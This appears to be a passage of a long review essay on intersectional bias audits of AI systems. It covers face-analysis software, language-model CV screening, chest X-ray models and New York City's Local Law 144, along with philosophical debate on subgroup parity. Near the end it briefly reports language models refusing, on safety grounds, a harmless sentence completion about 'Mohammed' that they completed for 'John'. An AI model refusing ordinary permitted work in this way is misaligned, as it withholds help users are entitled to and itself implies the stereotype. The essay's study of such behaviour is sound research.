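The paper defines its error rate as one minus "positive predictive value", which for women would be the share of faces labelled female that belonged to men. But its figures are consistent only if the error rate is the share of each group's faces that the software misclassified. If Face++ misclassified 34.5% of the darker-skinned women and 0.7% of the darker-skinned men, then about 99% of the darker-skinned faces it labelled female belonged to women. The paper reports this figure as the "true positive rate", so it seems to have swapped the two terms.

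Unlike in the example of 400 loan applicants, checks by sex alone or skin type alone would have revealed disparities in all three products, but they would have misidentified which people were served badly. Face++ misclassified 16.5% of everyone with darker skin and 4.7% of everyone with lighter skin, but only about 2 of the 318 darker-skinned men.

### More than the sum of two gaps

The results look like a direct confirmation of Crenshaw's claim that Black women's experience is greater than the sum of racism and sexism. For IBM, adding the gap for lighter women and the gap for darker men to the error rate for lighter men predicts an error rate for darker women of

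0.3 + (7.1 − 0.3) + (12.0 − 0.3) = 18.8%.

The actual rate was 34.7%, so the interaction is 15.9 percentage points, or about 43 of the 271 women. The 95% confidence interval for the interaction is about 9 to 23 points, so sampling error does not explain it.

Multiplying the ratios gives a different answer:

0.3 × (7.1 / 0.3) × (12.0 / 0.3) = 284%.

This prediction is impossible because no error rate can exceed 100%, and it makes darker-skinned women seem to do far better than expected. It is unreliable because it starts from the 0.3% error rate for lighter-skinned men, which represents one error among 385 men. If IBM's software had misclassified two of them, the prediction would have dropped to about 160%.

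Multiplying odds, as logistic regression does, avoids impossible rates but still gives a predicted error rate of 78%. Multiplying the rates of correct answers gives 18%, close to the additive figure. So IBM's row supports the claim on some scales and contradicts it on others.

Face++ provides better evidence. Adding the separate effects of skin type and gender predicts an error rate of 5.9% for darker-skinned women, and multiplying them predicts 5.3%. Both predictions are low because the software was no less accurate on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men. The real rate was about six times either prediction. For Microsoft, adding predicts 7.7% against a real rate of 20.8%, and the multiplied prediction can't be calculated because the software made no errors on lighter-skinned men.

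Error rates alone do not establish why the software failed. Photo quality was one possible cause, because nearly all the darker-skinned people in the set sat in African parliaments, whose portraits tended to have lower resolution and more variation in pose. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by looking at South Africa alone, where the pictures were more consistent and skin tones varied widely. Microsoft's software misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in that subset and nobody else. The subset included only about 27 lighter-skinned women, too few to show that the software was reliable for them, but poor photographs could not account for the whole pattern.

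"Gender Shades" suggests that skin tone may not fully explain the higher error rates for darker-skinned women. Darker skin might be correlated with facial shapes or ways of presenting as a woman that were rare in the training photographs. The companies had not disclosed those photographs, so outsiders could not check this.

### What the companies did

All three companies released new versions within seven months of the first audit. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in 2018, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out, and found error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. Being named in the first audit probably led the three companies to improve, since Amazon and Kairos had access to the same published method but nobody had published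 their error rates.

IBM said in 2020 that it would stop selling general-purpose software for recognising and analysing faces. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw the feature that guessed sex and age. This helped some people more than any gain in accuracy could have, because software with only two labels for sex will misdescribe nonbinary people.

Later audits tested face recognition, which matches one photograph with another. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms and found that searches of an FBI mugshot collection produced more false matches for Black women. A false match can lead the police to the wrong person, which is much more serious than mislabeling a portrait.

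### Language models that rank CVs

Auditors test language models by giving them identical job applications under different names, a method economists use to test employers. Most of these audits cover the underlying models because outsiders cannot access the screening products that employers buy. The results therefore show how a model tends to judge candidates, but an employer's system may add rules or instructions that change the outcome.

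Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that texts about similar things get similar lists. The study used 554 real CVs and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations, with a name added at the top of each CV. It used 20 first names for each combination of race and sex, all with the surname Williams, which is common among both Black and white Americans. For each job, the researchers selected the 10% of CVs closest to the description, then tested whether the names in the selection were evenly split between groups.

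Three models and nine occupations make 27 tests for each comparison. White names won about 85% of the tests for race alone and Black names about 9%. The comparisons between subgroups were less uniform:

| Comparison | First group favoured | Second group favoured | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men and Black men | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Black women and Black men | 18 | 4 | 5 |
| White women and Black women | 13 | 7 | 7 |
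| White men and white women | 5 | 7 | 15 |

Black men lost to white men in every comparison and to Black women in most. Race mattered much more among men than among women, which readers cannot tell from the single figure of 85%.

The gender results are harder to accept. With race ignored, 14 tests favored men's names and 3 favored women's. Yet more tests favored women's names than men's among white candidates, and the same was true among Black candidates. This is possible because each test selects its own top 10%, but Wilson and Caliskan do not discuss it.

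The race result also depends on how common the names are. The white names were chosen to be about 5.5 times as frequent in a very large body of text as the Black men's names, in line with the make-up of the US population. When the test used white names that were no more common than the Black ones, the result reversed, with Black names favoured in 14 tests and white names in 6. The models may therefore have been reacting partly to how familiar the names were. Applicants would still be affected, because their names really do differ in this way, but the cause is uncertain. The comparison between Black women and Black men avoids this problem because their names were about equally common.

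An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to score about 361,000 invented CVs from 0 to 100. They drew each candidate's education, experience and skills at random from real distributions and assigned the names at random, so the groups were equally qualified on average. The jobs were all entry-level. Compared with white men, the model's scores were:

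- 0.379 points higher for Black women
- 0.223 points higher for white women
- 0.303 points lower for Black men

These differences are tiny on a 100-point scale but matter near a cutoff. If an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of candidates would get through. Black women's chances would be 1.7 percentage points higher than white men's, and Black men's would be 1.4 points lower.

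Black women scored 0.156 points above white women, while Black men scored 0.303 points below white men. A check on race alone would almost have missed these differences because they average to −0.074, which is about a quarter of the gap among men and not significant at the usual 5% level. This is close to fairness gerrymandering in a real model, although the differences don't fully cancel and the gender gap is still clear.

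In the version published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025, An and colleagues added four more models, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. They report higher scores for women, and a bias against Black men in "many" of the models. Their summary for general readers, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025), says in one place that most of the models penalise Black men and in another that all five do.

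### When counting disadvantages gives the wrong order

Black women came last with the face classifiers, but in the GPT-3.5 scores they came first and Black men came last. Counting one disadvantage for being Black and another for being a woman would predict the first result but not the second.

An and colleagues suggest that the models learned stereotypes specific to Black men. Wilson and Caliskan point to research showing that human employers have associated Black male applicants with crime. If this explanation is right, being male does not help a Black applicant evaluated by these models, and may hurt. Crenshaw's crossroads metaphor, in which harm can come from any direction, fits this result better than her basement metaphor, in which the people with the most disadvantages are at the bottom. Auditors should measure every subgroup instead of deciding in advance which one is worst off.

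Other tests have ranked the groups differently. According to the review of earlier work in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), one set of tests found that models gave the least favourable advice about people with names associated with Black women, across 42 ways of wording the request. Another, with 750,000 requests about hiring and pay, found that models favoured white women's names. The tasks differ, so these results don't contradict one another, but they rule out a fixed ranking of groups for language models in general.

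### Newer models, fewer subgroups

More recent audits find smaller gaps, or gaps in the opposite direction. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on pairs of profiles for 6,007 real job postings, asking whether to call each candidate back. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, called back white candidates 2.12 percentage points more often. None of the later models significantly favoured white names. Most of them favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and most also favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or gender.

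GPT-3.5 also favoured men in this audit, by 1.92 points, whereas An and colleagues found that it favoured women. One audit used yes-or-no answers and the other used scores, and their CVs and instructions also differed. Any report of "the model's bias" therefore needs to describe the task.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether the form of the question can reverse an audit's result. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, covering hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated applications one at a time, accepted or rejected them, or ranked them in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests, and no reversal appeared. The clearest hint of a gap in hiring was that the models rated applications with Black names 0.047 points higher on a scale of 1 to 5.

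When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four applications that differed only in the name, the models ranked them equal every time. Asked later what such a request was for, the models usually answered that it was a test of fairness or bias. But they also ranked applications equal when only a hobby differed, so the ties may simply reflect identical qualifications. To disguise the test and get informative rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran varied the quality of the applications and balanced the names across them. In this version, the first candidate on the list gained 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to any they found for race or sex.

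Neither study reports results for Black men. Gao and colleagues created profiles for all four combinations of race and gender, then published one gap for race and one for gender. Vohra and Ravikiran used names from eight combinations, then compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with white ones, and women's names with men's. If a model rated Black women 0.20 points above white women and Black men 0.10 points below white men, the average gap would be 0.05 points in favour of Black names, about what Vohra and Ravikiran found. Their data may not contain this pattern, but the published comparisons cannot rule it out.

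*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested for an interaction between race and gender and found no evidence of one. Six models played job-seekers of different races and genders and scored their interest in job advertisements from 1 to 10. When the advertisements' wording carried coded signals of exclusion, the scores were lowest for the Black personas, at 6.80 for women and 6.78 for men. These scores measure an applicant's reaction as simulated by a model, so they don't show how the same model would score a Black man's CV.

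All the CV audits rely on names, which are a weak signal of identity and often suggest class as well as race. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 40 first names for each of eight combinations of race and gender, and its labels describe what a name suggests, not anyone's actual identity. An employer's system may also respond to dialect, college or a gap in employment, and a test that changes only the name will miss any bias based on them.

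### Missed diagnoses

Medical audits can measure harm more concretely by tracking underdiagnosis, in which a model misses disease in a patient who has it. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yuzhe Yang and colleagues, 2025) used five datasets from around the world to audit models that can detect many diseases in chest X-rays without specific training on each. Compared with radiologists, the models consistently underdiagnosed marginalised groups such as women and Black patients, and the rates were higher still for Black women. An earlier audit of X-ray models by Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern for Hispanic women.

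This is the order that a count of disadvantages would predict, unlike the order in the CV scores. It is also easier to interpret, because a missed disease is bad for any patient, while a high CV score for one group comes at the expense of another. However, the true gap could be larger than the measured one, because the recorded diagnoses in large X-ray collections often come from radiologists' reports. If the radiologists also overlooked disease in Black women, the records would list those women as healthy and the audit would count the model's misses as correct.

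Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant differences by race or sex when language models decided which emergency patients needed urgent care. But their triage ranking test was too imprecise to rule out small differences. As in hiring, they published no figures for Black women.

### New York City's audit law

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which forbids employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* calls the law one of the first anywhere to require an independent bias audit of an algorithmic system.

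The auditor calculates a rate for each group. For a tool that selects candidates, this is the share selected, and for a tool that scores them, it is the share who score above the median. The result is an impact ratio:

impact ratio = rate for the group / rate for the group with the highest rate.

The city's rules require these ratios for each sex, for each of seven categories of race and ethnicity, and for each of the 14 combinations of the two. The lowest ratio among the combinations is the measure that Ghosh and colleagues proposed, and it would reveal a tool that accepted only Black men and white women.

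The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although ordinary discrimination law still applies. A high ratio does not rule out bias. At the cutoff that An and colleagues used for GPT-3.5, about 33% of Black men and 36% of Black women would pass, a ratio of roughly 0.91. That is well above the four-fifths threshold, even though the model systematically gave Black men lower scores because of their names.

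Auditors may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but they must justify the decision and still publish the group's size and its selection or scoring rate. The rule is meant to avoid unreliable ratios for small groups, but it is based on a group's share of the data rather than its size. In a pool of 100,000 applicants, an auditor could omit a group of 1,900 people, whose rate would be accurate to within a few percentage points. In a pool of 200, the auditor would have to publish a ratio for a group of 5.

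Groups defined by a combination of attributes are also more likely to fall below the limit than groups defined by a single attribute. If 3% of applicants are Native American and half of those are women, the auditor must report a ratio for Native Americans but can omit the ratios for Native American women and Native American men, who are each 1.5% of applicants. Black women's share of the General Motors workforce in 1973 would also fall below the limit if it were their share of an applicant pool.

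Few employers seem to have published audits or notices. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may not have been breaking the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule people's conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether that applies. Wright and colleagues called this null compliance, because an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law. An employer with an embarrassing ratio has a reason to decide that it is exempt, so the published ratios are probably better than those of hiring tools in general.

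In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced Local Law 144. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and its inaccurate compliance checks, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the department had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers. The department had particular difficulty when employers did not disclose their use of AI or publish an audit, according to a statement reposted by the local news site 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*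 that the department has committed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, so employers may face stricter checks.

### Causes, and people missing from the data

A subgroup audit is good at locating a gap, but not at explaining it. Buolamwini and Gebru found that one of four groups accounted for most of the errors in three products, and the companies could act on that without knowing the cause. A similar audit at General Motors would have shown how badly the 1974 layoffs hit Black women, but not that a seniority rule determined who was laid off.

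People who never reach a system do not appear in an audit of it. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women start an application that begins with a recorded video interview. All the men finish the interview, but half the women give up. The tool then passes 20% of the men and 20% of the women who finish, so the impact ratio is 1. But among those who started, 20% of the men and 10% of the women passed. An auditor could correct this by counting everyone who started, but that would still leave out women who heard about the interview and never applied.

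Plaintiffs in a lawsuit may obtain evidence that outside auditors cannot. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, which sells AI screening software to many large employers, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. Plaintiffs in such cases can demand internal records, which could show how the developers built the software and how employers used its scores. The suit also covers age, which a Local Law 144 audit of the same software would not have to include.

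## Philosophical argument: whether equal rates across subgroups amount to intersectional fairness

Suppose a lender approves 45% of applicants from each of four groups: Black women, Black men, white women and white men. The lender satisfies subgroup parity for race and gender, but the philosopher Kong argued in 2022 that such a lender may still be unfair to Black women. Kong was objecting to the definition of intersectional fairness as subgroup parity, which many computer scientists use.

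Auditors could have good reason to measure whether rates are equal across subgroups even if equal rates do not define fairness. Doctors similarly take temperatures, although a patient with a normal temperature can be seriously ill. Kong accepts that equalising rates across subgroups is "a step forward" but objects to treating it as the whole of fairness.

### Why face datasets contained few Black women

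Kong objects that the equal-rates definition is about combinations of attributes, while intersectionality is about combinations of oppression. On this view, Black women are oppressed because racism and sexism shape what it is like to live with those two labels, not simply because both labels apply to them.

The example is face-analysis software, which made most of its errors on darker-skinned women. An obvious explanation is that the training pictures showed mostly white people and men. Kong asks why they did. Companies often pay online workers to gather and label pictures. When asked for human faces, these workers may pick mostly white and male ones without noticing, because they live in a society that treats white men as typical people. The engineers who receive the pictures may not notice either. Few of them are Black women, and technology companies rarely create jobs for people who have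 studied racism or sexism.

The workers also can't easily object. Milagros Miceli and colleagues interviewed such workers in Argentina and Venezuela, and describe them as earning little and risking a ban from the platform if they ignore instructions. In this account, Black women can be harmed without anyone disliking them. This follows the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who argued that oppression can be structural, with well-meaning people causing harm by following ordinary habits and rules.

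If this is right, a company that adds photographs of Black women to its dataset will improve one product, but the same kind of process will produce its next dataset. But parts of the account are conjecture. Kong says only that the workers may have been biased, and the companies in the best-known audit had not disclosed their training pictures. Researchers could test the idea by comparing the workers' instructions with the pictures they sent back. If a client had asked for photographs of film stars, the client's choice of source would explain the dataset's makeup better than the workers' assumptions would.

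In *Are Parity-Based Notions of AI Fairness Desirable?*, Foulds and Pan (2020) offer a partial reply. They agree that enforcing a mathematical definition without regard to its social setting is a "band-aid", but consider such definitions useful as part of a solution. They also repeat the argument of Foulds and colleagues that oppression is itself a reason for parity, even though the formula does not mention oppression. For example, poverty, racism and bullying lower some students' grades, so a model that predicts grades accurately may be an unfair way to choose students.

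The face-analysis example also supports another reply, which Kong does not make. The inquiry into workers, engineers and pay begins with a table of error rates by subgroup. Without that table, people would have had much less reason to ask why the pictures included so few Black women.

Kong takes a similar view of mortgages. In 2017 American lenders rejected 18.4% of Black applicants and 8.8% of white applicants, and Kong agrees that more even rates would be desirable. But a lender could equalise the rates without changing the credit-scoring system or the inequalities of wealth left by slavery and segregation. The objection shows that equal rates are an incomplete account of fairness, though the rates may still be informative.

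### How finely to divide people

Kong also describes a company that trains a hiring model on 25 years of applications. The model predicts which applicants will succeed, and the company defines success as staying at least four years and getting at least one promotion. Managers hardly ever promoted Asian women, many of whom left, so the model ranks Asian women low. Subgroup parity for race and gender would require the company to hire from every combination of the two at about the same rate.

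Suppose most Asian men who held work visas and had attended East Coast universities succeeded at the company, while few who were US citizens and had attended West Coast universities did. The model will prefer the visa holders. The definition does not help the company decide whether to equalise rates between these two groups as well.

If the company keeps adding attributes, it will eventually have more subgroups than people. Thirty yes-or-no attributes produce 2³⁰ subgroups, more than a billion, or about three for every US resident. Most subgroups would be empty, and many of the others would contain one person, whose acceptance rate can only be 0% or 100%. Equal rates would then require giving everyone the same answer, unless the company used a lottery. Kong points out that parity between individuals takes no account of race or gender, so it is unclear how it would address bias against women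 of color.

Dividing groups endlessly could also help employers in court. Gasdaglis and Madva (2020), in *Intersectionality as a Regulative Ideal*, imagine twelve Asian American women who sue over race-based sexual harassment. The employer could answer that no two of them suffered the same discrimination, because some are of Vietnamese descent and others Chinese, and some are middle class and others working class. The division could continue even past individuals, since one woman's situation changes as she ages, moves or loses her job.

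*Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) points out that it is unclear where to stop dividing people into subgroups. In its example, survey questions on religion, race, country of origin and sexual orientation alone produce 2,520 combinations.

Kearns and colleagues consider only groups large enough to measure and simple enough to describe. Kong objects that a group may be rare in the data because of the oppression it faces. A company could instead use only legally protected attributes, but the law changes slowly, and protection for sexual orientation and gender identity is fairly recent. Some groups, like the nonbinary travellers for whom the airport scanner had no category, do not appear in the data.

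Kong concludes that critics can call any stopping point arbitrary, and that choosing one repeats the fairness gerrymandering that subgroup parity was meant to prevent. This conclusion is too strong, because a choice is arbitrary only if there is no good reason for it. Kong considers legal and statistical reasons for stopping but does not discuss evidence of how a group comes to be treated badly.

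In the hiring example, visa holders may stay for four years because many work visas tie people to their employer, and leaving would put their right to live in the country at risk. If so, the company has partly mistaken dependence for success, which is a good reason to check results by visa status. If it finds no link between West Coast universities and missed promotions, and only a handful of employees attended them, it has no comparable reason to check by university. Even without its own data, a company can have reason from social theory to suspect that disability affects hiring.

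Gasdaglis and Madva offer a more general answer, which is to treat intersectionality as a regulative ideal, Immanuel Kant's term for a principle that guides inquiry without being a claim about how the world is. A biologist can look for differences within a species without assuming that there are always more to find. In the same way, Gasdaglis and Madva ask researchers to work as though any social category might affect any other, and to look for these links in order to expose and oppose injustice. This avoids the regress, which follows from the claim that every category always depends on every other. Researchers can look for such connections while accepting that some do not exist.

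Their main example is a 2014 experiment by the sociologist David Pedulla. Participants read a job application for assistant manager of a shop and recommended a starting salary. The applicant was called either Brad Miller or Darnell Jackson, and had been president of either a student advisory council or a gay student advisory council. Participants recommended lower salaries for the straight Black man and the gay white man than for the straight white man, but not for the gay Black man. They saw the gay Black applicant as less threatening than the straight Black applicant, and these perceptions predicted the salaries they suggested. The results give a reason to divide Black men by sexuality in a study of pay offers, and the perceptions of threat offer an explanation for the difference.

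This answers the philosophical regress, but an auditor still has to publish a finite list of groups. Evidence of mechanisms is also easiest to find for groups that researchers already study, so a list based on it could leave out groups that earlier researchers neglected. A sensible auditor would publish the reasons for each choice and give people outside the list a way to challenge it. Even then, a model could satisfy parity for every listed group and still treat an unlisted one badly. A well-chosen list is therefore good enough for measurement, but fairness cannot be defined as equal rates across it.

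### Thirty white men and three Black women

Suppose 30 white men and 3 Black women apply to a graduate programme in philosophy. If a model admits a third of each group, it chooses 10 white men and 1 Black woman. Kong argues that this is unfair because it reproduces Black women's exclusion from the field. In a 2018 survey, Black people held 1.1% of American doctorates in philosophy and 8.8% of those in all subjects. By one estimate from 2016, about 40 Black women had ever earned a philosophy doctorate in the United States. Students may never apply if they see few Black women among their professors or if the department does not take their interests seriously.

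Simple arithmetic explains why parity cannot correct this:

share of those admitted = share of applicants × (group's admission rate / overall admission rate).

When the rates are equal, the fraction in brackets is 1, so the people admitted have the same make-up as the people who applied. Kong suggests that the programme may need to admit two or even all three of the Black women. If it has 11 places, the possibilities are:

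| Black women admitted | White men admitted | Rate for Black women | Rate for white men | Black women's share of places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 33% | 33% | 9% |
| 2 | 9 | 67% | 30% | 18% |
| 3 | 8 | 100% | 27% | 27% |

A defender of parity could reply that the example may show an unfair pool of applicants, not an unfair choice among the 33. Kong does not discuss this reply. If 30 Black women had applied, equal rates would have admitted 10 of them. The programme could keep equal rates and work on mentoring, teaching and recruitment. An auditor could also compare admissions with the number of philosophy undergraduates in each group, which would reveal some of the exclusion that admission rates do not show.

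This reply shows that other rates could detect part of the problem, but it does not answer the objection to the definition. The programme would satisfy subgroup parity every year even if it did nothing about the pool. If each generation of professors comes from a pool that the previous generation discouraged, equal admission rates could leave the field largely unchanged for a long time.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) criticises formal definitions for a different reason. It finds that following popular definitions in college admissions would produce a class that is less diverse and less academically prepared than a college could admit by designing its policy around those two aims. So someone who cares about academic standards but not about theories of oppression can also reject equal rates as a goal.

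Equal rates do not guarantee equal treatment of applicants. Ferrara points out that a model can favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the two biases cancel out. A lender might reward steady employment more in women than in men, but also penalise career breaks more in women. Its approval rates for women and men could then be equal even though individual women gained or lost because of their sex.

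Kong's positive proposal is less complete than the criticism. If unequal rates can be fairer than equal ones, the programme needs a rule for choosing between admitting two Black women and admitting three. Kong offers both as examples but doesn't give such a rule.

### Merit, law and unequal rates

Many liberals would object that fairness is owed to individuals. If the programme admits two Black women, a white man loses the tenth place he would have had. He did not create the culture of philosophy departments, and he may be disabled or the first in his family to attend university. Intersectional writers have reason to take this objection seriously, since they hold that people with one advantage often have disadvantages too.

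A related objection concerns merit. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) contrasts intersectionality with infra-marginality, which treats differences between groups in ability or risk as the legitimate results of effort, talent or choice. Under infra-marginality, a lender should apply the same risk threshold to everyone and accept whatever rates result for each group. This objection applies both to requiring equal rates and to requiring higher rates for disadvantaged groups.

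Foulds and Pan answer with a comparison that President Lyndon Johnson used in 1965. Two people run a race, one with shackled legs. When the race is stopped, the shackled runner has covered 10 yards and the other 50. Removing the shackles and restarting from those positions would leave an unfair gap of 40 yards. Foulds and Pan believe that measured merit often contains gaps like this, though they accept that the choice between equality and merit partly reflects political values.

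The comparison makes the remedy look easier than it is, because the judges know the shackles caused the gap. A lender or university rarely knows how much of a difference in income or grades comes from injustice. The reply is stronger where research has traced the difference to particular barriers than where someone infers injustice from the difference alone.

American law is a more immediate obstacle. In 2023, a year after Kong's article, the Supreme Court ruled against the race-conscious admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. A university that gave Black women a higher chance of admission because of their race would now very probably lose in court. Similarly, Title VII has since 1991 forbidden employers to adjust test scores, or use different cut-off scores, on the basis of race or sex. This can also stop an employer from equalising rates if that requires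 lowering the cut-off for Black women.

*Race-Aware Algorithms*, an article in the *California Law Review*, argues that the law leaves more room to take groups into account than people assume. Developers make many choices when they build a model, but people tend to imagine that there is one correct model and that any concern for groups departs from it. Removing a feature that creates an arbitrary obstacle is a way of avoiding discrimination, so it should not have to meet the strict tests for affirmative action. For example, an employer that stops penalising gaps in employment applies the same new rule to everyone. The argument does not obviously cover an employer that adds points to an application because the applicant is a Black woman.

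None of this settles what is fair, since laws can be unjust. But the legal objections are to treating people differently, which an auditor doesn't do by counting how many people a model accepted from each subgroup.

### Advantage and the power to appeal

In *Where fairness fails*, Hoffmann (2019) argues that fairness research has inherited from American discrimination law a focus on disadvantage that ignores how institutions produce advantage. Hoffmann considers the subgroup method of Kearns and colleagues an improvement on checking one attribute at a time, but writes that intersectionality "is not a matter of randomly combining infinite variables". Intersectional analysis also examines how some people came to be above the ceiling in Crenshaw's basement image.

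In one sense, a table of rates already shows advantage. If a lender approves 60% of white men and 30% of Black women, an auditor can describe the gap as an advantage for one group or a disadvantage for the other. Hoffmann's point is about the standard behind the decisions. Disability scholars have shown that a building without wheelchair access assumes one way of moving around and shuts out people who could otherwise do the job. An employer could invite disabled and non-disabled applicants to interview there at the same rate. An audit of those invitations would find no gap, and the employer would have no reason to notice that the building suits some applicants better than others.

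Hoffmann also argues that equal error rates can have unequal consequences, because wealthier people have more time and money to contest a mistake. Suppose a lender wrongly rejects 100 of 1,000 creditworthy applicants in each of two groups. In the richer group, 60 people appeal and win, and in the poorer group, 20 do. The error rate is 10% for both groups before appeals, but afterward it is 4% for the richer group and 8% for the poorer one.

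An auditor could address part of this problem by measuring errors after appeals, a reply Hoffmann does not consider. The example would then be a reason to choose a better statistic. But even if both groups ended with a 4% error rate, people in the poorer group might have given up wages or borrowed money to appeal, and they would still have less say over how the lender makes decisions. Hoffmann says these criticisms are not a "fatal diagnosis" for fairness research. They suggest that auditors should study appeals and entry requirements alongside rates.

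### Distribution and relations

The disagreement over parity partly reflects a disagreement about equality. Distributive theories hold that a society should share out certain goods equally, such as income or opportunity. In a chapter on *Relative notions of fairness*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan ask why differences between groups matter and which groups should concern us. Kong (2025), in *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?*, sets out the three views of equal opportunity that they distinguish and the statistic that goes with each:

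| View | What it requires | Related statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Similar chances for people with similar qualifications now | Calibration: people with the same score have the same rate of good outcomes |
| Middle | Decision-makers discount differences in qualifications that injustice caused | Equal error rates |
| Broad | People of equal ability and ambition can realise their potential equally well | Statistical parity |

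Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan prefer the middle view. The broad view, which resembles John Rawls's theory of justice, applies mainly to institutions such as schools, which lenders cannot reform by adjusting a model.

Their view takes social structure into account. They discuss a study of Uber drivers that attributed the pay gap between men and women to experience, speed and location rather than discrimination. They reply that women may leave the job sooner because customers harass them, may face more criticism for driving fast, and may avoid profitable areas that feel unsafe. A distributive theorist can count all of these as unequal burdens.

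Kong argues that distributive theories still miss a kind of wrong. Image-tagging software has labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas. The people in the photographs may not have lost a job or a loan, but the label repeated an old insult. Kong explains this wrong using relational equality, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's view that the point of equality is for people to live together as equals. Anderson identifies three forms of hierarchy that prevent this: society may stigmatise a group, institutions may give its interests less weight, or its members may be subject to unaccountable power.

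A distributive theorist could reply that respect is also a good, so society should distribute it equally. Kong answers that respect is a relation between people and cannot be divided like money. Even if it could be, the reason for equal shares would be that people are moral equals, which is the relational principle. An example that is not Kong's supports this answer. If the software insulted every group at the same rate, it would satisfy parity but would not create mutual respect.

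Attempts to repair demeaning output by adjusting rates have gone wrong. Google had adjusted its Gemini model to show more diverse people, and in 2024 the model produced images of an Asian Nazi soldier and a Black woman as pope. In another case that Kong cites, language models finished a sentence about John getting into a plane by saying he flew to Hawaii. They refused on safety grounds to finish the sentence when it was about Mohammed, which kept a possible stereotype out of the text but still implied it.

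In 2022, Kong urged researchers to concentrate more on non-distributive fairness than on distribution. In a later article, Kong holds that distributive and relational equality are equally fundamental, drawing on Nancy Fraser, who argued that racial and gender injustice involve both economic inequality and a lack of recognition. Kong fears that a purely relational theory would lead people to neglect lost jobs and income. This is a practical reason for keeping both principles, but it does not prove that one could not explain the other. A bank that rejects Black women because of their race is also treating them as inferiors, so a relational theorist can condemn the rejection without a separate principle about how loans are distributed.

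Which principle is more basic matters less to an auditor. Unequal loan approvals need an explanation under either theory, but the relational theory also requires the auditor to examine what a system depicts, whom it leaves out and whether people can challenge it.

### Parity as a definition and as a measurement

The admissions example is the strongest case against parity as a definition, because the programme can achieve perfect parity while almost no Black women enter the field. The gorilla label is a second counterexample, since the wrong does not depend on how often the software gives insulting labels to other groups. The argument about oppression and attributes is weaker on its own, because a definition need not mention the causes of injustice if it reliably detects the results. Counterexamples like these are needed to show that subgroup parity does not reliably detect them.

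The definition also has a problem unrelated to intersectionality, because it requires parity of some statistic and different kinds of parity conflict. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants in one subgroup would repay a loan and 40 of 100 in another. A lender with perfect foresight makes no errors in either, so its error rates are equal, but its approval rates are 60% and 40%. To equalise approval rates at 50%, it must reject 10 people in the first subgroup who would repay and accept 10 in the second who would not. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of early warning systems that vendors control, cites proofs that no method can satisfy all the common measures when groups differ in this way. Someone therefore has to choose between the measures for reasons other than parity. Replacing equality with a minimum standard, as *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* proposes, avoids some of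 the conflict, but someone still has to choose the groups and the statistic.

None of these arguments rules out subgroup parity as a measurement, but they limit what an auditor can infer from it. Equal rates do not establish that a system is fair, and a programme that took Kong's advice and admitted two of the three Black women would show a large gap but would not be unfair for that reason. *Fairness Theatre* uses fairness measures in this limited way and does not claim that they reveal structural injustice.

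The harm caused by a gap between the four subgroups' error rates also depends on how people use the model, which an auditor cannot learn from the rates alone. Kong suggests that courts could use predictions of reoffending to help defendants with poverty or addiction instead of keeping them in jail. Suppose such a model wrongly labels Black women as high risk more often than anyone else. Some of them would lose their freedom because of the error if the court jailed people with high scores, but if it offered housing and treatment instead, they would receive help they did not need, although the label could still stigmatise them.

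## Research practice: reviews of the literature and projects built on intersectional theory

Reviews of published papers give a rough idea of how many researchers define intersectional fairness as subgroup parity, the definition Kong objected to. A few projects have started from intersectional theory instead of from a table of subgroups.

### Thirty papers on fairness

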